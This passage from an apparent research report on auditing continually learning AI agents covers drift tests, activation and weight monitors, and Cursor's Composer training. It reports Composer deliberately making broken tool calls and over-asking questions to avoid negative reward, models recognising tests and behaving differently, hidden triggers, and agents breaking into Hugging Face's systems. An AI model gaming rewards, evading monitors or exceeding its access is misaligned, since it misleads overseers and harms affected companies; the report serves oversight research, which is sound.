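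An auditor could add an exclusion condition by telling the model that its recent training included bad advice and asking it to answer as it would have before. In the matching inclusion condition, the auditor would ask the model to answer as its recent training inclines it to. But a model could pass the exclusion test by using general knowledge of how a well-behaved assistant replies. Passing would therefore show that the model can control the behaviour, but not that it remembers where the behaviour came from. The simpler comparison between reasoning on and off is more useful for an audit because developers actually choose between those two settings.

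### Which earlier version to use

Kaplan compared most versions with one trained on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of training in general. This comparison can hide damage from ordinary training. After training on correct advice alone, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 points, and the rate for Qwen without reasoning fell by 31 points. Neither drop shows up when the correct-advice version is the baseline.

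An auditor therefore needs two comparisons. Comparing the agent with the version the developer last approved shows how much it has changed in total. Comparing it with a matched copy, given the same amount of training on data that nobody suspects, helps to show what caused the change. All three should be tested on the same server, because scores can differ by up to 3 points between servers.

Some developers instead compare each version with the one before. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring how often consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or refusing, for the same requests. This works well for finding sudden changes and the updates that caused them, but it can miss gradual changes.

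Suppose an agent refuses 90% of dangerous requests on the day its developer approves it, and the rate then falls by 0.2 points a day. The auditor puts 1,000 requests to each version. Treating the replies as independent, the standard error of a difference between two consecutive days is

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 1.34 points.

With 1,000 requests a day, the smallest drift an auditor can detect from one day to the next is nearly 3.8 points, which is 2.8 times the standard error. Detecting a daily change of 0.2 points would take about 350,000 requests a day. However, 1,000 requests are enough if the auditor waits for the daily changes to add up and then compares the agent with the approved version.

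| Comparison | True drift | Chance that the test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| With the day before | 0.2 points | 5% |
| With the approved version, after 10 days | 2 points | 30% |
| With the approved version, after 20 days | 4 points | 79% |
| With the approved version, after 30 days | 6 points | 98% |

The 5% in the first row is hardly more than the false-alarm rate, so an alarm from a daily test would be almost no evidence of drift. Because the approved version doesn't change, the auditor can send it 10,000 requests once and reuse the results. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting the drift after 16 days instead of 21.

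Slow drift can go unnoticed even when each update is carefully reviewed. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every update in a series can improve an agent's score on a time-limited test while its score without the limit falls. It recommends a light check of each update and an occasional, more thorough one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 commercial model services by comparing neighbouring periods, and flagged 37 suspected changes over more than four months. That method suits cases where a provider abruptly swaps one model for another, but an agent that learns every day is expected to change, so detecting a change adds little information.

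A fixed reference also becomes a nuisance eventually, because the developer will have approved many improvements since. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests a "bridge test" whenever the reference changes. The new reference replaces the old one only if it is no more than a stated amount worse, and these allowances add up:

largest total decline = allowance for the current agent + sum of the allowances for all the replacements.

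If an agent is allowed to be up to 2 points worse than its reference, and each of 12 monthly replacements of the reference is allowed to lose up to 1 point, the agent could be 14 points worse than the original after a year without failing a test. Statisticians call this kind of decline "bio-creep", a term from medical trials in which each new treatment need only be almost as good as the last. A developer can add up the allowed losses in advance and decide whether the total is acceptable. The 14-point limit holds only if the questions and scoring stay the same throughout, and even then there is a small chance, set by the auditor, that the decline is larger.

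Lonkar's method also needs many samples. In a simulation, it never accepted a harmful update, but with 5,000 samples per test it accepted only about 53% to 76% of the useful ones. With 20,000 samples, it accepted all the useful updates. Lonkar hasn't tested the method on a real agent.

An approved change shouldn't trigger an alarm. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) has the developer declare, before training, where behaviour is supposed to change, and then measures changes only outside that region. For the cooking assistant, the region might be warnings in recipe conversations, and a lost warning about bleach would fall outside it. The declaration is much like the document of agreed changes that an auditor needs to classify a change as drift.

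Finally, the auditor has to decide what a test must show before accepting an update. One rule is to accept an update unless a test finds harm, which makes the least precise test the easiest to pass. Another is to accept it only if a test shows that any harm is below a set limit. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compared these rules in one simulation that divided the test into 32 parts. The first rule released a harmful update in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%.

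### A test that an auditor can stop at any time

Testing an agent against a fixed reference every day makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, thirty independent tests on an agent that never changes have nearly an 80% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing only once, on a date fixed in advance, would keep the rate at 5%, but an auditor doesn't want to ignore obvious signs of trouble until then.

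Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two versions behave differently. Both versions answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates the replies from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. If b is the earlier version's score and b′ the current one's, then

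new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

Here φ is a small neural network that looks for differences between the two sets of scores. It uses only earlier prompts, so each bet is set before its result is known. The tolerance ε is zero if the auditor wants to detect any change, however small. The auditor concludes that behaviour has changed when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, this threshold is 20.

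If the versions behave identically, the bets are fair and no strategy can make money on average. If 1,000 audits of unchanged agents each start with £1 and stop on reaching £20, their total wealth can't exceed £1,000 on average, so on average no more than 50 of them, or 5%, can reach £20. This limit, called Ville's inequality, applies to the whole audit, so the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5% even if the auditor checks the balance after every prompt and stops at any time.

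*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a simpler betting rule to decide whether an agent should keep a change to its own instructions. The rule always stakes half of the current wealth and ignores questions on which both versions of the agent do equally well. It can also test for drift. In this invented example, the auditor asks the cooking assistant and its earlier copy the same household questions. The wealth grows by half when only the earlier copy gives a safety warning, and falls by half when only the current assistant does.

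| Questions on which the versions differed | Which version gave the warning | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Earlier copy | 2.25 |
| 3 | Current assistant | 1.13 |
| 4 to 6 | Earlier copy | 3.80 |
| 7 | Current assistant | 1.90 |
| 8 to 13 | Earlier copy | 21.62 |

The auditor can stop after the thirteenth difference, because the wealth has passed 20. If the versions differ on one question in ten, this takes about 130 questions.

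Staking half the wealth works well only for large changes. It loses money in the long run unless the earlier copy gives the warning in more than 63% of the differing cases. If the true share were 60%, the wealth would tend to shrink and the auditor would probably never detect the drift. With a stake of 20%, the auditor would detect it after roughly 150 differences. The neural network in Richter and colleagues' test learns how to bet as the audit goes on, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the right stake.

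Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning, saving ten versions of each as they went. With up to 2,000 prompts, their test detected even the least changed versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. When they compared an unchanged model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

The tolerance reduces the wealth with every bet. At ε = 0.0038, the difference that Richter and colleagues measured between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, the tolerance divides the wealth by about 45 over 1,000 prompts. Only a larger change can increase the wealth fast enough to offset this. The test still needs a program that can score the behaviour, and it isn't designed to find rare changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never set off.

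Later work has made such tests cheaper and more flexible. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) pays people to check only the prompts on which two versions disagree, because the others can't reveal a difference in accuracy. This cut the typical number of human labels from 2,906 to 327. The method can also cover an unlimited series of updates with one error budget, but its guarantee applies to tasks with definite answers, such as classification, and not to open-ended conversation. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses four simultaneous bets to decide whether an update raised accuracy by more than a set amount, lowered it by more than that amount, or did neither. An auditor can therefore also stop early when the result is favourable.

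Other successors help auditors who don't know what to look for. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets the auditor choose each probe based on earlier answers. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose descriptions of what may have changed, and then bet on them. Because the change could begin at any time, their method starts a new bet at every step and adds up the winnings. It will eventually raise a false alarm, but the auditor can set how long that takes on average. The method needs only a modest sample of unchanged behaviour, collected before monitoring begins. As few as 30 examples worked well in their experiments.

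### Screening 10,000 adapters

A company that gives each user a private adapter has thousands of agents to check. Suppose it tests 10,000 adapters at the 5% level, and 100 of them have drifted, each by exactly the minimum detectable drift. The test will find about 80 of these and raise about 495 false alarms among the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in seven will be real.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. An adapter then fails only if a result as extreme as its own would occur by chance at most five times in a million. This nearly eliminates false alarms, but the test detects only about 4 of the 100 drifted adapters. To detect 80 again, the company would have to ask every adapter about 3.7 times as many questions.

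A false-discovery correction is less strict, because it only limits the expected share of alarms that are false, say to 10%. A two-stage approach is better still in this example. The company keeps the ordinary 5% test as a first screen, then retests each of the roughly 575 adapters that fail it, using four times as many questions, all new, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Method | Questions needed, relative to the first screen | Drifted adapters found, out of 100 | False alarms |
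|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test alone | 1 | 80 | 495 |
| Bonferroni correction | 1 | 4 | Almost none |
| False-discovery correction (10%) | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| 5% test with a larger follow-up | 1.23 | 79 | 0 or 1 |

The follow-up works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a second check adds nothing if it wrongly passes exactly the same updates as the first, and the same goes for false alarms. If a judge mistakes the blunt style one user prefers for carelessness, it will do so again on new questions. The follow-up should therefore use a different judge, or a person, as well as new questions. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes another option, an AI investigator that examines the training data and both versions of a model and rates the risk from 0 to 10.

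The company could also pool the results. Averaging over 10,000 adapters makes the random error 100 times smaller than for one adapter. In this example, the pooled test has an 80% chance of detecting that something has drifted, but it can't identify which adapters are responsible. Pooling is much more useful when all the adapters have moved slightly in the same direction. If a single adapter's standard error were 2 points, a drift of 0.1 points in every adapter would be too small to detect in any one of them, but the pooled drift would be five standard errors from zero.

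Widespread drift of this kind is plausible, because Sui and colleagues found that users' adapters have many changes in common. But pooling also magnifies any shared measurement error. Even a 0.1-point difference between servers would look exactly like drift, and Kaplan saw differences of up to 3 points. The company should therefore run a null test on the whole procedure by screening thousands of copies of an unchanged adapter.

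Betting tests allow similar choices. An auditor can average the wealth from all the adapters and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. *The Price of Peeking* (2026) mentions averaging as one way to combine bets. To identify individual adapters with a Bonferroni correction, the auditor flags an adapter only when its own wealth reaches 200,000, which takes about four times as many bets as reaching 20.

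Asking even one question per adapter takes a lot of compute when there are many adapters, so a first screen that takes less would help. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used adapters' weights, without running the models, to separate adapters with deliberately planted triggers from harmless ones without error. Drift from ordinary use may be harder to detect in the weights.

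### Agents that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work, but models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures this ability in leading models, notes that it can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because somebody is watching, or badly because it has noticed that its actions have no real consequences.

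Commercial models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which has already complicated their evaluation. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment test. OpenAI found that training models not to scheme reduced covert misbehaviour but also made them more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the test. Kaplan cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model seemed to know it was being tested.

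*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In one experiment, adding statements such as "this is a test" to the reasoning of open models, or removing them, had little or no effect on the models' answers. In another, models that had learned about safety tests during training seemed to behave more safely even when they didn't mention being tested. Counting such mentions may therefore miss cases where awareness of a test affects behaviour.

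Kaplan's probes were easy to recognise as tests, and two AI judges gave them an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like test questions. But answers to the self-interest stems that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. On 11% to 15% of probes, the unmodified model and the versions trained on medical advice mentioned being tested in their reasoning. This rose to 75% when Kaplan put harmful examples in the context, though those examples produced no drift. Recognising the tests doesn't seem to explain the main results, but the study didn't include a model that was deliberately hiding something.

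Comparing two versions does offer some protection. If both recognise tests equally often and react in the same way, the distortion largely cancels out. The danger is that an agent gets better at recognising tests as it learns. Suppose an agent refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 80% when it doesn't. At first it recognises 30% of the test questions, so its measured refusal rate is

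0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 80% = 85.7%.

Six months later, it recognises 60% of them, and it now refuses only 70% of the requests that it takes to be real. Its measured rate is

0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 70% = 87.4%.

The test shows a small improvement, although the agent has become 10 points less safe in actual use.

To guard against this, an auditor can take requests from the agent's real work, remove private details, and give them to frozen copies of both versions. The auditor then compares the drift on these requests with the drift on ordinary test questions. If the agent has become worse on the real requests but not on the test questions, it may have learned to recognise tests. But most users never ask for malware or the recipe for a toxic gas, so the auditor will have to write some of the most important questions, and an agent is most likely to recognise those.

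## Looking for drift in activations and weights

An agent that recognises a test question may answer it well and still behave worse at work. An auditor who can run the model directly can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes before writing each word. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that accompany traits such as sycophancy or power-seeking, and they can measure how far a model has moved along each pattern since an earlier version. In experiments, these measurements distinguished harmful training from harmless training very well. But none of the experiments followed an agent that kept learning from its users, and several results suggest that the measurements would need frequent recalibration for such an agent.

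### From activations to a direction

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, its activation, which the next layer uses as input. To find the pattern for a trait, researchers record activations while the model shows the trait and while it shows the opposite, then average each group. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the two averages, the direction of the trait is

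d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖,

where dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1. The researchers then give the same prompts to the reference version and the adapted model and average the activations of each. The reading is the part of the shift that lies along d:

reading = (h_adapted − h_reference) · d.

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products.

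Suppose activations had only two numbers. When the cooking assistant follows an instruction to be careless, its activations average (5, 6), and when it follows an instruction to be careful, they average (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so d is (0.6, 0.8). On neutral prompts, the reference version averages (4, 3) and the adapted assistant averages (5, 5). The shift is (1, 2), and the reading is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2 in the direction of carelessness. The reference version's average has a length of 5, so the reading is 44% of that length.

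Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced directions of this kind for character traits in 2025 and called them persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains that software can build a persona vector from only a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or suppress the trait by subtracting the vector from the activations while the model runs.

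### Seven traits, tracked during training

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate monitor, which measures seven traits at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers wrote five instructions that embody it and five that contradict it, then combined each instruction with 30 questions. This gave them 150 activations from each set of five instructions. They took every activation at the last token before the model begins its reply, so the model never had to write anything.

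They then trained adapters for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded the seven readings. They also measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions, and classed a saved version as dangerous if that rate exceeded 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on four training sets: insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths, and a mostly harmless mixture in which some replies complied with harmful requests. For each model, they used these runs to train a statistical program to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven readings. They then tested the monitor on three new training sets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number lists with bad associations. The table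 compares the monitor with simpler ones on the resulting 468 saved versions, of which 217 were dangerous.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait readings | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation shift, ignoring direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the adapter's weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

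The persona vector flagged nearly all the dangerous versions, but also a quarter of the safe ones. Nghiem and colleagues built this vector using Chen's method and used only one trait, so a larger set of persona vectors might do better. The size of the weight change hardly helped to identify dangerous versions, which is another reason not to base a drift bound on it.

The readings gave little advance warning. In the 24 training runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm before the model's answers crossed the 6% line in four runs, at the same saved version in 16, and afterwards in four. This may be because the program had learned to predict the model's current behaviour, not its future behaviour. The monitor's main benefit is that it reduces the amount of testing. Once somebody has calibrated it, an auditor can take a reading at every step and run the full set of test questions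 only after an alarm.

Harmless training also moved the models. About 79% of the variation between the calibration runs lay along a single line, which combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary maths moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but not as far. Distance along the line was also an unreliable measure of misalignment. Two Llama runs moved equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%, so the monitor needed the other readings to tell them apart.

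### A few harmful examples among many

A real user's history might contain only a few harmful examples. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, describes a method for this case. It runs the same prompts through both versions of a model and subtracts one set of activations from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into many separate features of which only a few are active at once, then processes the difference. CANARY discards the features that mostly reflect formatting and style, and calculates

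score = ‖filtered difference‖².

The method needs no list of traits or labelled examples of harm. The auditor compares the model's score with that of a version trained on clean data.

Parekh trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on medical advice. When just 1% of the examples were harmful, CANARY separated the contaminated model from the clean one perfectly. The contamination didn't show in the model's written answers until the harmful share reached 7.5%, even with a technique that exaggerates the differences between two versions of the model. Mixing in random text or a harmless legal persona didn't raise CANARY's score. Here the internal signal appeared at a much smaller share of harmful examples than the change in behaviour did.

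In the abstract, Parekh extends the 1% result to four models, but the experiments used 1% harmful examples only with this small Qwen model and 5% or 10% with the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, the score for one of the others was only about 0.82. The score for the Qwen model was also between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh trained it with a very small adapter, which is the case closest to per-user adapters. Parekh argues that such a small adapter can't hold much lasting harm anyway, but this is doubtful because Bozoukov and colleagues taught a model to write insecure code with a very small adapter.

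### Reading the weight change itself

An auditor can also examine the change in the weights, ΔW. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, to split it into parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part pairs an input pattern v with an output pattern u, and its strength σ measures how much the part contributes. The parts are ordered by strength, so the top ones are likely to reflect the most prominent things the model learned. With a rank-8 adapter, an auditor could look at all eight pairs for each matrix.

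The program monitors the 20 strongest output patterns from each of two matrices in every layer. It records how closely the model's activations normally match each pattern and flags any input that produces a match outside the usual range. In nine tests on models with hidden triggers, it flagged 93% to 100% of inputs containing the trigger and less than 1% of ordinary inputs. On models trained to forget certain topics, it flagged 36% to 95% of questions about those topics.

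Zhong and Raghunathan also used the patterns to discover that companies had emphasised mathematical problem-solving, emoji, and prompts for the image generator Midjourney when training open models. This is promising for an auditor who doesn't know what an agent has learned. But the program looks for unusual inputs, so it suits rare triggers better than gradual drift. If the cooking assistant drops warnings in everyday conversations, those conversations will become part of the normal range.

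The normal range also takes time to establish. The program guarantees a false alarm rate of at most roughly 2t/n, where t is the number of patterns and n is the number of ordinary inputs it has seen. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 patterns, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 inputs. The actual rate may well be lower than the guaranteed limit. But OpenClaw-RL updates its model after every 16 samples, and each update changes the patterns a little, so the normal range can shift while it is being established.

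Work on harmful dispositions in the weights is at an earlier stage. Kaplan mentions preliminary evidence from Fierro and Roger (2026) that changed weights can reveal emergent misalignment. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They applied this method to models with hidden triggers, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, and found that it helps an auditor discover hidden behaviour. Subliminal learning is a particularly useful test because an auditor could not have found the problem by reading the training data.

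### Turning activations into text

A reading of 2.2 needs interpretation, and somebody has to choose the trait to measure beforehand. Several research groups have therefore tried to translate activations into words. *LatentQA* trains a second model to answer open-ended questions about an activation. The Jacobian lens lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refined it in *Circuits Updates*.

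Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produce whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces

loss = average of ‖h − rebuilt h‖²,

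so descriptions that leave out important information do badly. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

These descriptions helped Anthropic trace one odd behaviour to its source. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language, often before the message gave any hint of it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language. For an agent that learns from use, a lead like this could narrow a search through months of logs to one kind of conversation.

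However, the descriptions often contain invented details. For example, the description of a passage about Korean history might name a source the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check only claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of what a model represents. They therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test by other means.

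The descriptions can also show that a model has recognised a test even when it doesn't say so. Signs of recognition were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Only two of 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic showed such signs, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. An auditor could use the descriptions to check whether an agent has become better at recognising tests since the last audit.

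Anthropic already monitors its production models by translating their activations into text, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, doesn't consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The invented details are one reason for caution. Demand for such monitors is growing anyway, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a monitor that reads only written reasoning may miss more.

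A monitor in production usually looks for individual acts. For example, the probes in Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) detect cheating for a higher reward as it happens. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. To measure drift with such a probe, an auditor would have to give the earlier and later versions of an agent the same tasks and compare how often the probe flags cheating.

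### Problems with an agent that keeps learning

Every reading depends on the assumption that a direction found in the reference version still means the same thing in the current agent. Suppose the direction for carelessness has turned, and the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 would mean no change. If the agent moves one unit towards carelessness, the reading along the old direction will rise by only 0.8. A one-unit shift unrelated to carelessness could raise the reading by as much as 0.6.

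Some evidence suggests that directions will last through fine-tuning. Kaplan reports that Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has. Shone and Dunlap likewise report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training.

The rule that converts readings into alarms may stop working even if the directions remain valid. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their monitor to models whose full weights they had retrained, it missed about 22% of dangerous versions. On a larger Qwen model it missed all of them, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration didn't fix this. This last failure is the most worrying for continual learning, because a newer reference version may already have drifted.

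As a simple precaution, the auditor can find the directions again in the current agent and compare them with the old ones. The auditor can also add the old direction to the current agent's activations and check that it still makes the replies more careless. For a system that turns activations into text, the equivalent check is whether the system can still rebuild the agent's activations accurately. None of these checks requires the auditor to judge whether the agent's behaviour is good.

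Persona vectors can also miss traits that nobody listed. An auditor can easily add more vectors, but the alarm rule also depends on examples of dangerous training. Nghiem and colleagues removed all the harmful-advice datasets from the calibration data, and the monitor still missed only 7.6% of dangerous versions. When they also removed a dataset of dangerous advice on extreme sports, it missed 68%. CANARY and the weight methods don't need a list of traits, but the auditor must then work out what has changed.

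Outside auditors usually can't take any of these readings, because companies don't give them access to the internals of closed models. Access can be even more limited after an accident. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses the investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It quotes the evaluation group METR as saying that its investigators couldn't even send questions to the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. A developer could run an auditor's code and hand over the readings, but the auditor would have to trust that the developer had run it on the right model.

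Each per-user adapter shifts the activations in its own way, so each has to be checked separately. Reading the activations takes fairly little compute. Screening 10,000 adapters with 115 prompts each means processing 1.15 million prompts, without generating any replies. If 100 of the adapters had drifted and Nghiem and colleagues' error rates applied, the screen would find about 98 of them and raise 198 false alarms. This is much better than the behavioural screen at the 5% level, which would find 80 and raise 495 false alarms. But those error rates come from models that changed a great deal after concentrated harmful training, and drift in a real user's adapter would probably be fainter.

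### Telling values from style and topic

If an agent has spent six months on recipes, its activations will have shifted for many harmless reasons. Suppose the first number in the two-number example tracks informality. An assistant that only became chattier might shift by (2, 0), giving a carelessness reading of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The auditor can correct for this by using only the part of the carelessness direction at right angles to informality, which is (0, 1). The chatty assistant's reading then drops to 0, while the earlier shift of (1, 2) still gives a reading of 2. The correction works only for styles the auditor thought to measure, and it discards real evidence if careless replies tend to be informal.

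Nghiem and colleagues tested the same worry in two ways. When they replaced their seven traits with seven directions for qualities such as formality, humour and verbosity, the monitor missed 37% of dangerous versions, so style alone doesn't account for its success. They also trained each model on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the harmless training moved the readings 72% as far as the dangerous training did. Even so, the monitor missed only 6.2% of the dangerous versions and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. An auditor should want a similar copy, trained on harmless answers to the same questions, before treating any shift as a change of values, especially because Kaplan's readings for power-seeking moved after training on correct advice.

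If the cooking assistant's reading rises only when it answers questions about food, the rise may reflect what it learned about recipes. A rise on questions about cleaning products, money and medicine would be harder to explain that way. The rise should also come with a change in how the assistant behaves, which the auditor should test with the assistant's reasoning switched both on and off.

Intervening on the model would give the most convincing evidence. In CANARY's contaminated Qwen model, switching off a small group of features while the model ran cut the rate of harmful answers from 70% to 10% without making its writing less fluent. The auditor of the cooking assistant could subtract the measured shift from its activations and see whether the warnings about bleach return. Anything that makes a model more cautious might also bring them back, so the auditor should also add the measured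 shift to the reference version, and a random shift of equal size to another copy. If only the measured shift makes the reference version stop mentioning bleach, that shift carries at least part of the changed disposition. If the measured shift only makes the replies chattier, the assistant has probably changed its style.

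## Observations of deployed systems that learn from use

Companies already train models on the reactions of real users, and some of these models have picked up unwanted habits. Cursor and OpenAI have each published an account of this. Outside researchers have also recorded large changes in models that kept the same name, but without access to the weights they could only suggest causes.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

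*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor used live use to train Composer, a model it developed for its coding agent. The method is reward-based training, as in OpenClaw-RL, but with real programmers instead of simulated ones. Cursor already had simulated coding environments, but found that programmers are much harder to simulate than computers.

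Cursor records how people respond to the work of its model, Composer. It calculates rewards from billions of tokens of these interactions and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. The rewards depend partly on the edits Composer makes. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback concerns the version being trained. Feedback on older versions would make training more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

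In A/B tests, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The first two measures are close to what the training presumably rewards, so improvement on them shows that the training worked as intended but provides little information about side effects. Jackson and colleagues' post gives no margins of error and reports no tests of refusals or honesty.

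The tests before release include CursorBench, which the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. Its tasks come from the company's own engineers and require a median of 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. It measures code quality, efficiency and how the agent behaves during a session, and a separate test covers ambiguous requests. These are good tests of a coding assistant, but a model that had become more willing to write malware could still pass them.

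Cursor also keeps replacing the tasks with harder ones. The median task in the third edition is more than twice as large as in the first. Scores from different editions aren't comparable, so an auditor who wanted to follow Composer over a year would have to keep using an old edition.

Jackson and colleagues describe the tests as a guard against a new version being worse than the previous one, but comparing each version only with the one before it can easily miss slow drift. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release 144 versions in 30 days. If each one refused dangerous requests 0.05 percentage points less often than the last, the refusal rate would fall by 7.2 points over the month.

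### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned two unwanted habits from this training. The first arose because Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began deliberately making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

Invented figures show why this paid. Suppose an attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for trying is

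0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

A broken call has no effect on training, which amounts to a reward of zero, so training would make honest attempts at hard tasks less likely without discouraging broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and treating them as failures.

The second habit Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were probably useful, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear. But because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became a bad choice, however often Composer did it. Without a correction, the share of replies containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

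Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught the second habit, but they don't say how anyone discovered the broken calls, how long either habit lasted, or how many released versions had it. A falling edit rate is easy to see on a chart. The broken calls were harder to find in the training data because the company was discarding those examples, though counting the discarded examples would probably have revealed them. An auditor should therefore ask to see what a developer filters out as well as what it trains on.

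Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes this kind of cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". The argument is convincing for faults that annoy programmers, and both of Composer's habits were fixed.

It is less clear whether either habit was value drift. Asking too many questions is a nuisance with little moral significance. Failing on purpose to protect a score is more worrying, because a model that learns to cheat on one task may also misbehave on others. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned on six other evaluations, including one for sabotage. More safety training on chat questions then made its chat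 answers look fine, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Jackson and colleagues don't report checking Composer for such wider effects.

Cursor later trained Composer 2.5 with written hints, as in OpenClaw-RL, inserting them at the step where the model had gone wrong. If Cursor kept these hints, an auditor could read more about this training than about its earlier training. It isn't clear whether Cursor still trains Composer on live use. In November 2026, the model menu on its home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and not Composer.

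### An update that users liked

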